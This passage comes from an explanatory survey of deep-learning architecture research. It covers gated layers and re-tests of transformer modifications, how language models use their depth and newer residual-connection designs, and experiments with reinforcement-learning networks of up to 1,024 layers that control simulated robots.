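In shorter repeated runs the loss varied by about 0.003 to 0.010, so the improvement of 0.041 is probably real. The table also shows that most of the improvement came from the multiplication, since the smooth curve did not help without a gate. The average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.76 to 74.56.

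Shazeer had no explanation for why multiplying helped, and joked, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Engineers adopted the design anyway, and by 2024 SwiGLU was the most widely used variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Testing the modifications again

Researchers published many other improvements to the transformer, but few caught on. To find out why, Narang and colleagues re-implemented them in one codebase and reported results for 51 variants of a model with 223 million parameters. They measured each variant's loss on new text after the initial training, then its scores on three language tasks after further training. They also trained each variant separately on English-to-German translation.

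Most variants did not help. Only 15 of the 51 finished with a lower loss than the standard model, and for two of those the gap was under 0.01. Narang and colleagues sorted the useful changes into overlapping groups:

- Some were minor. SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and a simpler form of normalisation lowered it to 1.821 while also running faster.
- Others used more parameters or more time. The lowest loss, 1.758, came from the Switch Transformer, which has 1.1 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.
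- Several, including the Switch Transformer, came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using.

Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, although a new design may need different ones. They argued that a useful change should work without delicate tuning. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Two improved on its first result, but neither matched the standard model. To check for programming mistakes, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who answered all confirmed that the code was right. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on the details of the software and task their inventors used to test them.

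Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team at Tencent, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tried 19 modifications of a model with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over 12 tasks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modifications significantly improved accuracy and five significantly reduced it. The larger improvement, 0.9 percentage points, came from a change to softmax. The other came from combining pre-norm attention with a post-norm feed-forward network, but at 3 billion parameters the training of this design collapsed in all three attempts, with the growing variance that earlier analysis of post-norm would suggest.

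Results with Hyper-Connections, a proposed replacement for the residual connection, can depend heavily on the setting. Hyper-Connections carry several copies of the main path, and learned gates control what each part reads from and writes to each copy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, they lowered scores by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, used them in a 15-billion-parameter model with a different optimiser, and the average over five benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 55.8. Developers have adopted versions of them in frontier models, although Zhang and colleagues write that the components "remain insufficiently understood".

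Poor tuning may explain part of this inconsistency. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many random hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only 4 settings per size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Researchers who try only a handful of settings can therefore reject a good idea. With a much more thorough search, the team found that pre-norm's advantage appears as models grow.

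### Deep or wide

In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, shape had little effect on loss even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Their networks ranged from 2 layers of width 128 to 207 layers of width 768. As a possible reason, they mentioned Veit and colleagues' idea that a deep residual network behaves like a collection of shallower ones.

The finding depends on what counts as a parameter. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of their count. When they included it, the number of layers appeared to matter a great deal. In small models, the table holds most of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a model with 3 layers and width 96 that has 5.2 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' method would count 0.33 million of them.

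More importantly, two shapes with nearly the same loss may not be equally useful for tasks. Narang and colleagues compared stacks of 6 to 24 layers at the same total size, making the feed-forward networks narrower as the stacks got deeper. The losses differed by only 1.4%, in line with the earlier result. But *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites work from 2021 in which depth had an unusually strong effect on task performance after further training.

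The shapes that designers have picked vary much less than the ones Kaplan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Layers | Width | Width ÷ layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard (2017) | 6 per stack | 512 | 85 |
| GPT-2, largest (2019) | 48 | 1,600 | 33 |
| GPT-3, largest (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | 128 |
| Narang and colleagues' standard model (2021) | 12 per stack | 768 | 64 |
| Zhao and colleagues' smaller model (2026) | 24 | 2,048 | 85 |
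| Zhao and colleagues' larger model (2026) | 28 | 3,072 | 110 |

The reasons for these numbers are mostly practical. Vaswani and colleagues explain that every part must output lists of the same length so that the residual additions work, but they don't explain why they chose 512. The GPT-3 paper states that the model's designers chose its dimensions to spread the work efficiently across their processors, and it cites the finding that the exact shape matters little. Zhao and colleagues followed the pattern of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and gave no separate reason for using 24 or 28 layers.

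### Trial as ordinary engineering

Choosing parts by trial is common in engineering, and a controlled trial can show that a part helps even if nobody knows why. Shazeer's comparison did this for gates, and a theory would not have made his measurements more accurate. Bad trials deserve criticism more than the use of trials does. A single run with untuned settings in one codebase is weak evidence, and the re-tests suggest that many published improvements had little more evidence than that.

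Even a good trial only covers what the testers measured. Narang and colleagues tested a variant called transparent attention, which had a loss 2% higher than the standard model's and translated slightly better, but scored 54.31 on SuperGLUE, compared with the standard model's 71.66. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each position independently, the loss rose by 2.4%, but average accuracy on the 12 tasks fell by 16 points, to 32%.

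Lourie and colleagues rely on a more optimistic rule, based on earlier experiments, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. Zhao and colleagues also held the data fixed. Their models' losses differed slightly, but such small differences should not have produced such large drops if the rule held for every architecture. The rule may still work for less drastic changes to the architecture.

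Vaswani and colleagues, who designed the transformer, had tuned it for translation before they tried it on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With hardly any further tuning, a four-layer version scored 92.7 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for the best earlier parser with similar training data. They wrote that it performed "surprisingly well". The score could not have been predicted from their ablations, which all measured translation from English to German.

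## How language models use their layers

GPT-3 has 96 transformer layers, each working on the output of the one before. Mathematicians have proved that some computations need many steps in sequence, so a deep network can do things that a shallow one can't. However, measurements inside trained language models suggest that they mostly don't use their depth to carry out such long sequences of steps.

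### What depth makes possible

Consider a function that doubles any number up to ½ and turns a larger number *x* into 2 − 2*x*. For numbers between 0 and 1, two units (a unit is one max(0, …) with its weights) are enough to compute it:

fold(*x*) = 2 × max(0, *x*) − 4 × max(0, *x* − ½)

The function's graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0, forming one tooth. Applying the function again to its own output gives two teeth, because the first output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further application doubles the number of teeth.

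| Times applied | Units in the deep network | Straight pieces in the graph | Units needed in a single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | at least 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,575 |

The last column follows from counting bends. In a single layer, each unit can bend the graph at one point, so a thousand units give at most a thousand and one pieces. A graph with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth can't come close to it, because some straight pieces would each have to follow several teeth. Telgarsky (2016) generalized this argument in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks*. For every whole number *k*, there is a network with about *k*³ layers of fixed width that a network with about *k* layers can approximate only if the shallower one has on the order of 2^*k* units.

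The theorem is about what some setting of the parameters could compute. It doesn't show that language contains anything like a sawtooth, or that gradient descent would find the right setting.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied how transformers handle problems closer to reasoning. Suppose a text lists 1,024 swaps of cups and asks where the ball ends up. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Twice as many swaps would take only one more round, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose depth grows this way can solve such tracking problems and determine whether a chain of links connects two points. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer with a fixed number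 of layers can do either for inputs of every length.

### Skipping layers in trained models

In 2024, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues deleted layers from trained language models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that they could remove half of the layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but that performance in mathematics suffered. Veit and colleagues had deleted blocks from image networks in 2016 with similarly mild results, which hinted that this would work.

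Pre-norm, the usual arrangement of normalisation, is one reason to expect later layers to have less effect. Suppose each layer adds a change of length 1 in a random direction. After 4 layers, the numbers on the main path have a combined length of about 2, so the next change is half as long as what it is added to. After 100 layers, it is a tenth as long. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, discourages this. Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem the curse of depth.

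To find out what the late layers do, Csordás and colleagues ran school mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, first with every layer and then with one layer skipped. They measured how much skipping the layer changed the contributions of all the later layers. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half, but the model's prediction changed just as much in both cases. The late layers therefore affect the prediction but hardly use each other's output.

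They then skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping late layers had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. If the late layers computed intermediate results that later tokens could pick up through attention, skipping them should have done more damage.

Another test, the logit lens, takes the numbers on the main path partway through the network and feeds them straight to the final prediction step to get an early prediction of the next token. From around the middle of the network onwards, these early predictions moved towards the final ones, so the second half seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens.

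Mathematics was the natural place to look for deeper computation, because a multi-step problem requires partial results. Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep a computation went in a single score:

depth score = sum of (layer number × effect of that layer) / sum of the effects

If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, the score is 2. Reversing the effects raises it to 3. The experiment used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 questions for each number of steps in a test that chains facts together. Harder problems did not have higher scores.

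They also compared two independently trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model was most similar to one halfway through the large model. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

Twenty problems per level is a small sample, and a difficulty label is only a rough guide to how many steps a solution needs. But the broader finding that models underuse their depth has held up. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found underused depth across sizes, training methods and tasks in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It also calls for better-validated measures of effective depth.

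Underused layers don't firmly limit what a model can do, because when a model writes out its reasoning, every new token passes through all the layers and can draw on the results already written down. Csordás and colleagues describe this as moving the sequential part of the work out of the layers and into the text.

### Composition, smooth steps or averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three hypotheses about what the layers do:

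- Composition: each layer builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's.
- Smooth dynamics: the layers are short steps along a smooth path, and more layers follow the path more accurately.
- Averaging: many similar layers each make a rough attempt at the same change, and their errors partly cancel. This resembles the committee explanation of residual networks.

Researchers first ran Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, on about 2 million tokens of web text. For each token, they measured the angle between the list of numbers entering a layer and the list leaving it. An angle of 0° means the layer kept the direction, and 90° means the new direction is unrelated to the old one.

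The first and last layers turned the list by nearly 90°. The layers in between turned it by much smaller, fairly even amounts, which Liu and colleagues approximated as 26° each. This pattern fitted 99.6% of the tokens. The rest stopped changing early, and the ones Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. If the layers worked by composition, one would expect simple tokens to stop changing early much more often.

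Comparing Pythia models of different depths gave stronger evidence. The middle layers of deeper models made smaller changes, with an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This contradicts composition, which predicts that a deeper model keeps the same early steps and adds new ones at the end. Smooth dynamics and averaging both predict the smaller changes. Only smooth dynamics also predicts that the changes made by neighbouring layers point in similar directions, and in Pythia they mostly did not.

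The two remaining hypotheses also imply different relationships between the loss and the number of layers, *n*. With averaging, independent errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/*n*. With smooth dynamics, each of the *n* steps has an error of about 1/*n*². If these errors are independent, they add up to about 1/*n*^1.5, which gives a loss proportional to 1/*n*³.

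To measure the exponent in real models, Liu and colleagues used 203 data points reconstructed from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022. They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data, where *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants:

loss = *a* / width^0.98 + *b* / layers^1.2 + *c* / training tokens^0.30 + a constant

The depth exponent, 1.2 ± 0.3, is consistent with 1 and far from 3. The next table shows how much of the depth-limited part of the loss remains when only the number of layers doubles.

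| Depth exponent | Left after one doubling | Left after two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (low end of the fit) | 54% | 29% |
| 1.2 (best fit) | 44% | 19% |
| 1.5 (high end of the fit) | 35% | 12.5% |
| 3 (smooth dynamics) | 12.5% | 1.6% |

These percentages apply only to the depth term. If a model had a loss of 2.50, with 0.10 of that due to limited depth, doubling its layers would lower the loss to about 2.44, and doubling them again would lower it to about 2.42.

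The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, and it did equally well on data points left out of the fit. But Liu and colleagues proposed it because it was plausible, rather than deriving it. They also dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, because these did not follow the power law.

Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the exponents on toy networks without attention, training students of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers were random and unrelated, and so gave no smooth path to follow, the exponent was near 1. With identical teacher layers, which produce a smooth path, it rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. But when the teacher's predictions were very confident, the students learned slowly and the exponent stayed near 1. An exponent near 1 could therefore also come from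 smooth dynamics in a model that hasn't finished learning. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely for language models, but it can't be ruled out from the fit alone.

Composition may also occur in a weaker form, with averaging inside groups of layers while the groups work in sequence. Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". They scrambled the landmark's name, restored the original numbers at one place in the network at a time, and measured how likely the model was to answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that gathered information about the landmark and a later one that extracted the city. Their measurements cover three families of open models, all much smaller than today's leading systems.

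### Letting layers choose what to read

A plain residual connection adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Several redesigns let the network learn the weights instead, in the hope that late layers will receive more useful input.

Hyper-connections keep several copies of the main path and mix them with a learned grid of numbers at every attention or feed-forward step. Repeated mixing can make the signal explode, much as gradients can in plain deep networks. To prevent this, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), in which the grid's entries can't be negative and every row and column adds up to approximately 1. Mixing then averages the copies without amplifying them.

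DeepSeek used mHC in its V4 models, but the constrained mixing may contribute very little. Zhang and colleagues switched the parts of mHC on and off in a 15-billion-parameter model.

| Design | Loss | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residual connection | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| mHC without mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| mHC with unconstrained mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Unconstrained mixing, fixed reading and writing | 1.660 | 56.0 |
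| Constrained mixing, fixed reading and writing | 1.678 | 52.5 |

The differences among the best four designs are too small to rank them, but the last row shows that constrained mixing on its own did no better than a plain residual connection. Zhang and colleagues removed the mixing and calculated the reading and writing weights for four steps at a time. With 30 billion parameters, this simpler design averaged 63.1 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for mHC and 59.3 for the plain connection. At the largest width they tested, it added 2.4% to the training time instead of about 7%.

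The constraint in mHC was meant to provide stability, but mHC was the less stable design in the stress test. At ten times the usual learning rate, its gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, while those of both versions without mixing remained stable.

Attention residuals, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Attention Residuals*, take a different approach. Chen and colleagues belong to the team behind the Kimi models. Their method applies the attention calculation to layers instead of words:

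input to a layer = weighted average of the token's embedding and all earlier outputs

Each layer scores the normalised outputs of the earlier layers against a learned query, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a variant called Block AttnRes saves memory by adding up the outputs within each block of layers. Later layers then weight these sums.

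Attention residuals and mHC both save computation. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, estimate that a plain model needs 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same loss as one with attention residuals, and 1.30 times as much to match one with mHC. Designers still work out the details by trial and error. Splitting ordinary attention into several heads had helped in 2017, but Qin and colleagues report that splitting attention residuals the same way made results worse. The 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) normalises the earlier outputs so that their sizes won't determine the weights, then applies a learned scale that can bring the size differences back. The paper says the scale was kept because it improved performance. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, propose another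 method, and their models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters had lower perplexity with it than with mHC or attention residuals.

### Testing depth at a fixed size

A redesigned architecture can score better without making better use of depth. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *DepthBench* to test the use of depth directly. They trained ten architectures, each in shapes ranging from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones, with about 400 million parameters per model. They trained every model on the same data and used the learning rate that best suited each architecture. If an architecture uses depth well, its loss should fall as the network gets deeper and narrower.

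| Architecture | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, plain residual connection | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Original hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

With the plain connection, the deeper network's loss was 0.8% higher, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little. The other two kept improving with depth up to 70 layers. Variants that only changed the normalisation showed weak or irregular trends. One of these, a proposed cure for the curse of depth, divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number.

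Wang and colleagues also skipped and swapped layers in the 32-layer networks, excluding the first quarter of the layers. In the plain network, swapping two late layers raised the loss by more than 15% for about 8% of pairs. The share of such pairs was 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals, so the order of the late layers matters much more in these networks.

The versions that companies use in their largest models gained less. mHC did best at 24 layers and Block AttnRes at 20. Wang and colleagues attribute mHC's result to the repeated averaging of its copies. If two copies hold 4 and 0, and each step replaces each copy with 90% of its own value plus 10% of the other's, they hold about 2.2 and 1.8 after ten steps, which makes them hard for the network to distinguish. In the 32-layer Block AttnRes network, the first eight layers mostly used the original embedding instead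 of each other's outputs, because no block was complete yet.

At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain. Wang and colleagues suspect the learning rate needed more tuning. Increasing depth from 16 to 70 layers also raised the computation needed to process 4,096 tokens by nearly half and more than doubled the memory for attention.

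### Tasks that reward depth

Some experiments suggest that ordinary transformers can use their depth when a task requires it. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on tracking problems like the one with the cups, and the number of layers needed for training to succeed closely matched their theory's predictions.

Csordás and colleagues found something similar in networks of 244 million parameters that they trained from scratch on mathematics problems. They replaced the numbers for one token at one layer with an uninformative average to see how far into the network the token still mattered. In the four examples they studied, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. Most examples with Llama did not show this pattern, even after further training on such problems. The networks used more of their layers when they had to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are largely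 unpredictable. Accuracy on problems with longer chains of multiplication and division than those in training also rose, from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for a design that reuses the same layers.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of depth separately from that of extra parameters. They trained groups of transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, making the deeper models in each group narrower to keep the total the same, and tested whether the models could handle new combinations of familiar parts. They reported that deeper models did better, but that the benefit of extra layers diminished rapidly. Csordás and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that depth does not help, while Wang and colleagues cite it as a sign that depth may help.

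In DepthBench, the deeper networks with hyper-connections or full attention residuals were also generally better at predicting reference answers in science, mathematics and, less clearly, programming. This measure is still a form of loss, and a model can assign a higher probability to a correct solution without being able to produce one.

These results suggest that language models underuse their depth partly because of their architecture and partly because of what they are trained to predict. Changing only the residual connection made extra layers more useful. The small mathematics networks, with no change to their architecture, used more of their layers once they no longer had to predict the questions. Language models mostly learn to predict ordinary text, and averaging over similar layers may be a good way to do that.

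## Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

Language models have dozens of layers and seem to make limited use of them. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and observing the results, networks usually have only two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more had brought little or no improvement. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots and examined what the robots learned to do. Of the ten cases, this is the most direct test of which capabilities appear when layers are added.

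### Learning to reach a goal without rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions. At each step, it receives a list of numbers describing the current state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and outputs an action, such as the forces to apply to those joints. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number that measures success, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. If the only reward comes from reaching a distant target, an untrained robot almost never earns one, so it has very little to learn from. A large network therefore seems hard to justify, because training provides so little feedback for each parameter.

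Wang's team used contrastive reinforcement learning, a method from 2022 that learns without rewards or demonstrations. Even an attempt that misses its target provides an example of how to reach the states it passed through.

A part called the critic learns from these examples. It consists of two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, and the other turns a possible goal into another list of 64.

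score = −(distance between the two lists)

(The published formula omits the minus sign, but training requires it.) For each state and action, the critic has to pick the right goal from many candidates. The right goal is a state reached later in the same attempt, and the others come from different attempts. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right goal's probability. If the right goal is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are at 3 and 4, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. Training lowers the loss by moving matching lists closer together and the others farther apart.

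The actor is a third network, which receives a state and a goal and outputs an action. Training adjusts it to output actions that the critic scores highly for that goal. The agent then makes new attempts, which become training data for the critic and the actor.

### Falling, walking and vaulting

Wang and colleagues used ten simulated tasks, in which a robot arm moves objects, a four-legged "ant" crosses mazes, or a humanoid crosses open ground or mazes. Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and the score is the number of steps that the agent, or the object in the arm tasks, spends near the goal. The networks consist of blocks of four layers with a residual connection around each block. Every layer includes layer normalisation and a smooth non-linearity. Deep networks did worse when the normalisation was removed, and also when the smooth non-linearity was replaced with one that cuts off sharply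 at zero.

These are the average scores for eight of the tasks.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 times |
| Arm, Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
| Ant, Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant, U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 times |
| Ant, U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 times |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
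| Humanoid, Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

Wang's team summarises the gains as 2–5 times for the arm, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times for the humanoid. The largest ratios are so high partly because the small networks scored close to zero. In the last row, the score improves more than a thousandfold, but the 64-layer humanoid still spends about 94% of its time away from the goal.

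The robots also moved differently as layers were added. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal, agents with 64 layers struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, some folded forward and vaulted over it, while others sat on it and wriggled across. Nobody had programmed these movements or shown them to the agent, and Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes the behaviours as "unanticipated".

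Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. Wang and colleagues call this the critical depth, and it ranged from 8 layers in the ant's Big Maze to 64 in the humanoid's U-Maze. They doubled the depth each time, so a jump between 8 and 16 layers could have happened anywhere in that range. An agent also earns no credit for getting closer to the goal without reaching it, which can hide gradual progress. For similar reasons, researchers dispute whether sudden jumps in language models are real.

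In the largest run, the critic's networks had 1,024 layers, but the actor had only 512 because the loss of a 1,024-layer actor exploded at the start of training. Performance in the U-Maze was still improving at this size. The run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

Parameter count alone can't explain the gains. Widening the 4-layer networks from 256 to 2,048 helped, but 8-layer networks of width 256 did better in all three tasks tested. They had only about 3% as many parameters as the widest 4-layer ones.

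### Better data or more capacity

A deeper agent might do better because it explores more and so collects more useful data, or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues trained three agents in parallel. One agent, the collector, made all the attempts. The other two, one deep and one shallow, trained only on the collector's data.

With a 32-layer collector, the deep learner clearly outperformed the shallow one in all three tasks, although both had the same data. With a 4-layer collector, both learners did badly. Greater capacity therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the environment. An agent that learns more from its data also acts better, and so collects better data for the next round. This loop could turn a modest difference in capacity into a sudden jump in the score, although the experiment did not test that.

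It is less certain what the extra capacity is used for. In the U4-Maze, the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic instead gave high scores to places on the route along the inside of the maze. This fits the idea that a deeper critic learns the layout, but the evidence is a picture of two critics' scores in a single maze.

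A test with unfamiliar journeys provides more support. Wang's team trained ants in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on longer journeys. The 4-layer agents reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. The 16-layer agents had moderate success, and the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest goal, in a maze spanning 6 units. The deeper networks had apparently learned to combine short journeys into longer ones, at least some of the time.

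Deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor in one arm task, but the actor mattered more in the ant's Big Maze, and the humanoid needed both to be deeper. Larger training batches made little difference to 4-layer networks but became useful as depth increased.

### Where extra layers did not help

Most reinforcement learning uses temporal-difference methods, which train the critic to predict future reward. The target for each prediction comes partly from the critic's own estimate at the next step, so errors in one estimate can spread to others. Wang and colleagues tried more layers with two common temporal-difference methods, SAC and TD3, and found no benefit beyond 4 layers and, in some cases, worse performance.

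The training objective therefore matters as well as depth. Wang's team points out that the contrastive critic solves a classification problem, picking one right answer from a list, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. Classification may be easier to scale than predicting a reward, but we can't conclude this from the comparison because the methods differ in other ways.

Depth also brought little benefit when contrastive agents learned offline, meaning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Going from 4 layers to 64 sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third. This seems to conflict with the shared-data experiment, in which the deep learner also made no attempts of its own but still benefited from depth. One difference is that the collector in that experiment kept adding new attempts as it improved. Wang's team left the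 offline problem to future work.

### Matching deep networks with fewer layers

A later paper, *ANCRe* (February 2026), reached similar scores with far fewer layers by changing the residual connections. Like attention residuals, its method gives each block a learned weighted average of the original input and all earlier blocks' outputs. This adds only ten parameters to a 16-layer network with four blocks. On four of the same tasks, the new connections sped up learning, and 16-layer networks could match or surpass ordinary 64-layer ones. *ANCRe* concludes that standard residual networks tend to underuse their depth.

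*ANCRe* also proves, though only for networks without non-linearities, that the placement of a connection can greatly affect how fast the loss falls. In a three-layer network with one shortcut around the first layer, the loss may fall no faster than 1/*t*², where *t* is the training time. If the shortcut goes around the first two layers instead, the loss falls exponentially.

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, has the critic score a short sequence of actions, usually three, instead of a single action. The actor outputs the whole sequence. In the ant's Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network trained this way matched a standard 16-layer one. On the humanoid tasks, action sequences did as well as single actions or better at every depth, but extra layers still helped.

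A sequence of actions should help because one small movement carries little information about where an agent is heading. Korniak and colleagues tested this on recorded attempts at an arm task by measuring how often the critic identified the right future in a batch. Adding one action to the state raised the critic's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 raised it by about 9.5. But despite the more accurate critic, the agent's success rate fell to nearly zero with 30-action sequences, because the actor could not learn to produce such long sequences well.

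Agents that collected their own data benefited only if they carried out the whole sequence before choosing again. When they chose again at every step, they did worse than the standard method. Some of the gain may therefore come from sticking to a plan.

Other researchers blame the contrastive objective. It pushes apart states from different attempts even when they are similar, which can distort the distances an agent needs to plan a long route. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) replaced this objective with a critic that estimates when the agent will reach the goal. The resulting 32-layer agents clearly beat 64-layer contrastive agents in 7 of 12 tasks. In one arm task, the new method achieved a nearly perfect score with 4 layers, while the contrastive method needed 16 to do comparably well.

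In the same experiments, the effect of depth depended on the training objective. In one version, only the first arrival at the goal counted. As depth increased from 4 to 32 layers, the share of attempts in which the humanoid reached the goal rose from under 40% to 100%, but it spent almost no time there because it lunged at the target and fell. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then trained the critic on sequences of 32 consecutive states instead of single goals, so that an agent had to stay at the goal to score well. With this change, time at the goal also rose with depth.

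*Arrive and Survive* (2026) adds a signal that indicates when the agent has failed. Its 8-layer agents matched or beat 64-layer contrastive agents on every task in its depth comparison, though they had information that the original agents lacked.

### Cause or compensation

Depth caused the improvement in the original experiments, since Wang's team compared networks that differed mainly in their number of layers. The later results show that networks could often reach the same score without the extra layers. Some of the 64-layer networks' advantage probably came from compensating for poorly placed connections, a critic that received too little information, or an unsuitable objective.

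The gains also look larger because the 4-layer contrastive networks performed so poorly. In the two humanoid mazes, SAC with networks of ordinary size did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agents, and training SAC on the U-Maze took 3 hours instead of 47. The 50-fold improvement in that maze is therefore measured against a method that had been failing, and a different method could reach a similar result without the extra layers.

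Even so, depth did more than compensate for these flaws, because agents generally still improved with more layers after the survival objective or the failure signal had fixed one of them. *ANCRe*'s comparison also stopped at 64 layers and left out the maze in which the humanoid vaulted the wall, so it can't show whether better connections would produce that behaviour in a smaller network.

Before the experiment, researchers had little basis for predicting these results. Residual connections and normalisation had made deep networks trainable in other fields, but evidence from reinforcement learning suggested that extra layers would help little. After seeing the results for 4 to 64 layers, one could reasonably have guessed that performance would improve further at 256, but the scores alone gave no reason to expect that the improvement would come from vaulting a wall.

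More recent work shows that some forecasts are possible in reinforcement learning. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents of different sizes on two video games. They compared the agents' scores on the same game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A formula fitted to small training runs predicted the ratings of agents trained with more computation. The error was equivalent to about 6 percentage points in the win rate at ten times the computation, and about 11 points at a hundred times. The same approach was much worse at predicting the average game score.

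Zheng and colleagues varied only the width of their networks, so their formula does not apply to depth. Progress was also uneven in one of the games, Craftax, where a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at first, fell behind when both had three times as much computation, and was ahead again at ten times. The researchers suspect that the agents were losing skill at fighting enemies while they learned to find the entrance to a dungeon. That change wouldn't show up in an Elo rating, which measures only how often an agent beats the others.

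## GPT-3: learning a task from examples in the prompt

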